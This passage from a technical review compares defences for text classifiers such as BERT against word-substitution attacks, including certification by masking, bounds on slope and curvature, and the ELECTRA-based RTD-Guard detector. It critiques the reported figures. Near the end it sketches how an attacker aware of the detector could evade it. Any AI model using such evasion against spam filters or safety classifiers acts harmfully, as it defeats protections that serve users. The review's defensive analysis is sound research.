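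β also makes the guarantee less strict than it looks. *MaskPure* approximates β by p when it calculates certificates. An attacker can choose the words that contribute most to the correct label, and β for those words may be higher than p. Setting β to 1 avoids this problem but certifies fewer texts.

RanMASK's certificate covers any replacement for the changed words, including misspellings, which SAFER's synonym table leaves out. It also covers opposites, so a positive review certified against one changed word keeps its label when "delicious" becomes "awful", even where a reader would change the label. The certificate covers only a limited number of changed words, and TextFooler changed 22% of the words in AG News articles, or about nine per article, to fool BERT. *RobustMask* (2025) applies the masking idea to models that rank texts.

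### Bounds on the network itself

A different kind of proof calculates how much the network's output can change when its input vectors change by a given amount. An earlier version, interval bound propagation, passes a range of possible values through each layer instead of a single value. The ranges widen from layer to layer. Zeng and colleagues consider the method hard to scale to BERT, although Li and colleagues list a version for transformers in their comparison of defences.

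Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, bound the slope and the curvature of the network. Let Mⱼ be the largest possible slope of an output F with respect to input coordinate j, and Tⱼₖ the largest possible second derivative with respect to coordinates j and k. If a swap moves the input by δ, then

|F(x + δ) − F(x)| ≤ Σ Mⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σ Tⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|

Training adds the sums of all the M and T values to the usual loss, which pushes the network towards gentle slopes and low curvature.

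If a network with two input coordinates has slopes of at most 2 and second derivatives of at most 4, moving each coordinate by 0.1 changes its output F by at most 0.4 + 0.08 = 0.48. If F were the margin and equalled 0.6, the label could not change.

Bouri and colleagues claim that including curvature gives a tighter guarantee than their earlier method, which bounds only the slope. But if M is the largest slope anywhere in the permitted region, the first sum is already a valid bound, 0.4 in the example, and adding a second term can only loosen it. Penalising curvature may still improve training, but the formula doesn't explain why.

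S-GBT covers LSTMs and CNNs, and each new architecture needs its own derivation. The networks in the experiments started from static GloVe vectors, so S-GBT currently provides no certificate for a contextual encoder like BERT.

The headline result is 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" for a CNN on Yahoo! Answers. The results table shows that this is accuracy under the PSO attack, which is a test result and not a proof. It also counts only the texts that the CNN classified correctly before the attack. Those were 63.3% of the total, so about 0.633 × 0.907 = 57% of all texts were still classified correctly under attack. Ordinary training gave a higher clean accuracy of 72.6%.

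The comparison with other defences may be unfair for the same reason. The figures for ordinary training under PWWS match those in Yang, Wang and He's earlier paper, so Bouri and colleagues may have copied some of the baselines from it. If the baselines are shares of all texts, the slope-only method's 67.3% under PSO is better than S-GBT's 57%, not 23 points worse.

### Detecting replaced words

A detector warns that someone may have altered the text, rather than trying to keep the label stable. The filter can then block the message or send it for closer inspection.

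Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, use the pre-trained encoder ELECTRA. In ELECTRA's training, a small model replaces some words in a text with plausible alternatives, and a second model, the discriminator, learns to tell for each word whether it is original. A word substitution attack leaves similar traces, so Zhu and colleagues use the discriminator without further training. Their detector works as follows:

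1. The discriminator estimates, for every piece of the text, the probability that someone replaced it.
2. The program masks the five pieces with the highest probabilities.
3. The classifier labels the text with and without the masks, and the program squares the change in its confidence in the label it first gave.
4. If the result exceeds 0.09, which corresponds to a change of 0.3, the program flags the text.

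In one example, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", and a news classifier changed its label from science and technology to world news with a confidence of 0.54. Masking the suspicious pieces restored the original label with a confidence of 0.96. Confidence in world news therefore fell from 0.54 to 0.04 or less, a squared change of at least 0.50² = 0.25.

Zhu and colleagues tested the detector on attacks against fine-tuned BERT classifiers. The table shows the share of attacked texts that it and four other detectors caught at a 10% false alarm rate, and their running times on 2,444 AG News texts. Strict TextFooler is TextFooler with Morris's tighter limits.

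| Detector looks at | TextFooler, AG News | BAE, AG News | Strict TextFooler, Yelp | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words that seem replaced (RTD-Guard) | 97.5% | 98.1% | 100% | 35 s |
| Effect of deleting each word | 96.5% | 91.4% | 100% | 384 s |
| Effect of masking words with large gradients | 95.4% | 90.6% | 100% | 168 s |
| Effect of replacing rare words with common synonyms | 82.4% | 65.0% | 79.7% | 78 s |
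| How unlikely the text is under GPT-2 | 69.5% | 23.0% | 13.9% | 123 s |

RTD-Guard caught between 96.3% and 100% of attacked texts across all 12 combinations of attack and data set. Zhu and colleagues attribute its advantage over the gradient method to which words each method masks in unaltered texts. Words with large gradients often carry the meaning, so masking them changes the classifier's confidence even when nobody has attacked the text. The words that look most out of place in an unaltered text are often names, and masking them changes the confidence less.

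A false alarm rate of 10% is high for a spam filter. In the earlier hypothetical test set, the detector would flag 90 of the 900 legitimate messages, compared with 18 that the filter blocked. If one message in 100 were attacked and the detector caught 98% of them, only 9% of its warnings would be correct. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more attacks. Text messages may cause more false alarms than news, since five masked pieces can be a third of a short message.

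The high detection rates may depend on poor synonyms. "Battalion leiter" is easier to spot than "claim your free award", which contains nothing unusual. The results for strict TextFooler do not rule this out, because Chiang and Lee found that its swaps often give words the wrong ending, which also looks out of place. Testing the detector on swaps that human judges accept would settle the question.

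Zhu and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knows about the detector. Their attacker queries only the classifier. The discriminator is public, so an attacker could run it privately and reject any synonym it flags. This would leave fewer synonyms to choose from, but the attacker wouldn't need to query the detector.

The attacker could also keep swapping words after the label changes. The detector relies on attacked texts being fragile, and they are fragile because TextFooler stops at the first success. If further swaps raised the confidence in the wrong label to 0.99, and masking five pieces lowered it only to 0.75, the score would be 0.24² = 0.06 and the detector would miss the attack. The extra swaps would also help the attacker against voting.

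### Costs and guarantees

Classifying a text once took about 3.6 milliseconds on Zhu and colleagues' computer. At that speed, RTD-Guard takes 14 milliseconds, Hauser's eight votes take 29 milliseconds, and classifying 5,000 copies for a SAFER certificate takes 18 seconds.

| Method | Work per message | Result | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hauser's voting | 8 classifier runs | A more stable label, no proof | The attack doesn't target the vote |
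| SAFER | 5,000 classifier runs | Proof against all listed swaps, with 99% confidence | The attacker uses the listed synonyms |
| RanMASK | Many masked copies | Proof against any change to a few words | The attacker changes no more words than that |
| S-GBT | 1 classifier run | A bound on the change in output | Swaps stay within a set distance; LSTM or CNN |
| RTD-Guard | 2 classifier runs and 1 discriminator run | A warning, no proof | Swapped words look out of place |

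A valid certificate covers every attacker who stays within its limits, including one who knows the model's weights, so it doesn't need to be tested against attackers who adapt to the defence. Voting and detection take much less computation and may catch word swaps outside any substitution list, but their measured success rates apply only to the attacks that researchers tried.

A spam filter receives only the final message, not the spammer's original wording. SAFER's certificate is still useful because its synonym relation works in both directions. If a message labelled legitimate has a certificate, every version of it allowed by the synonym table would get the same label, so swaps from that table didn't cause the label. A filter could reserve this computationally heavy check for messages it is about to deliver on a narrow majority, although a message without a certificate may still be legitimate.
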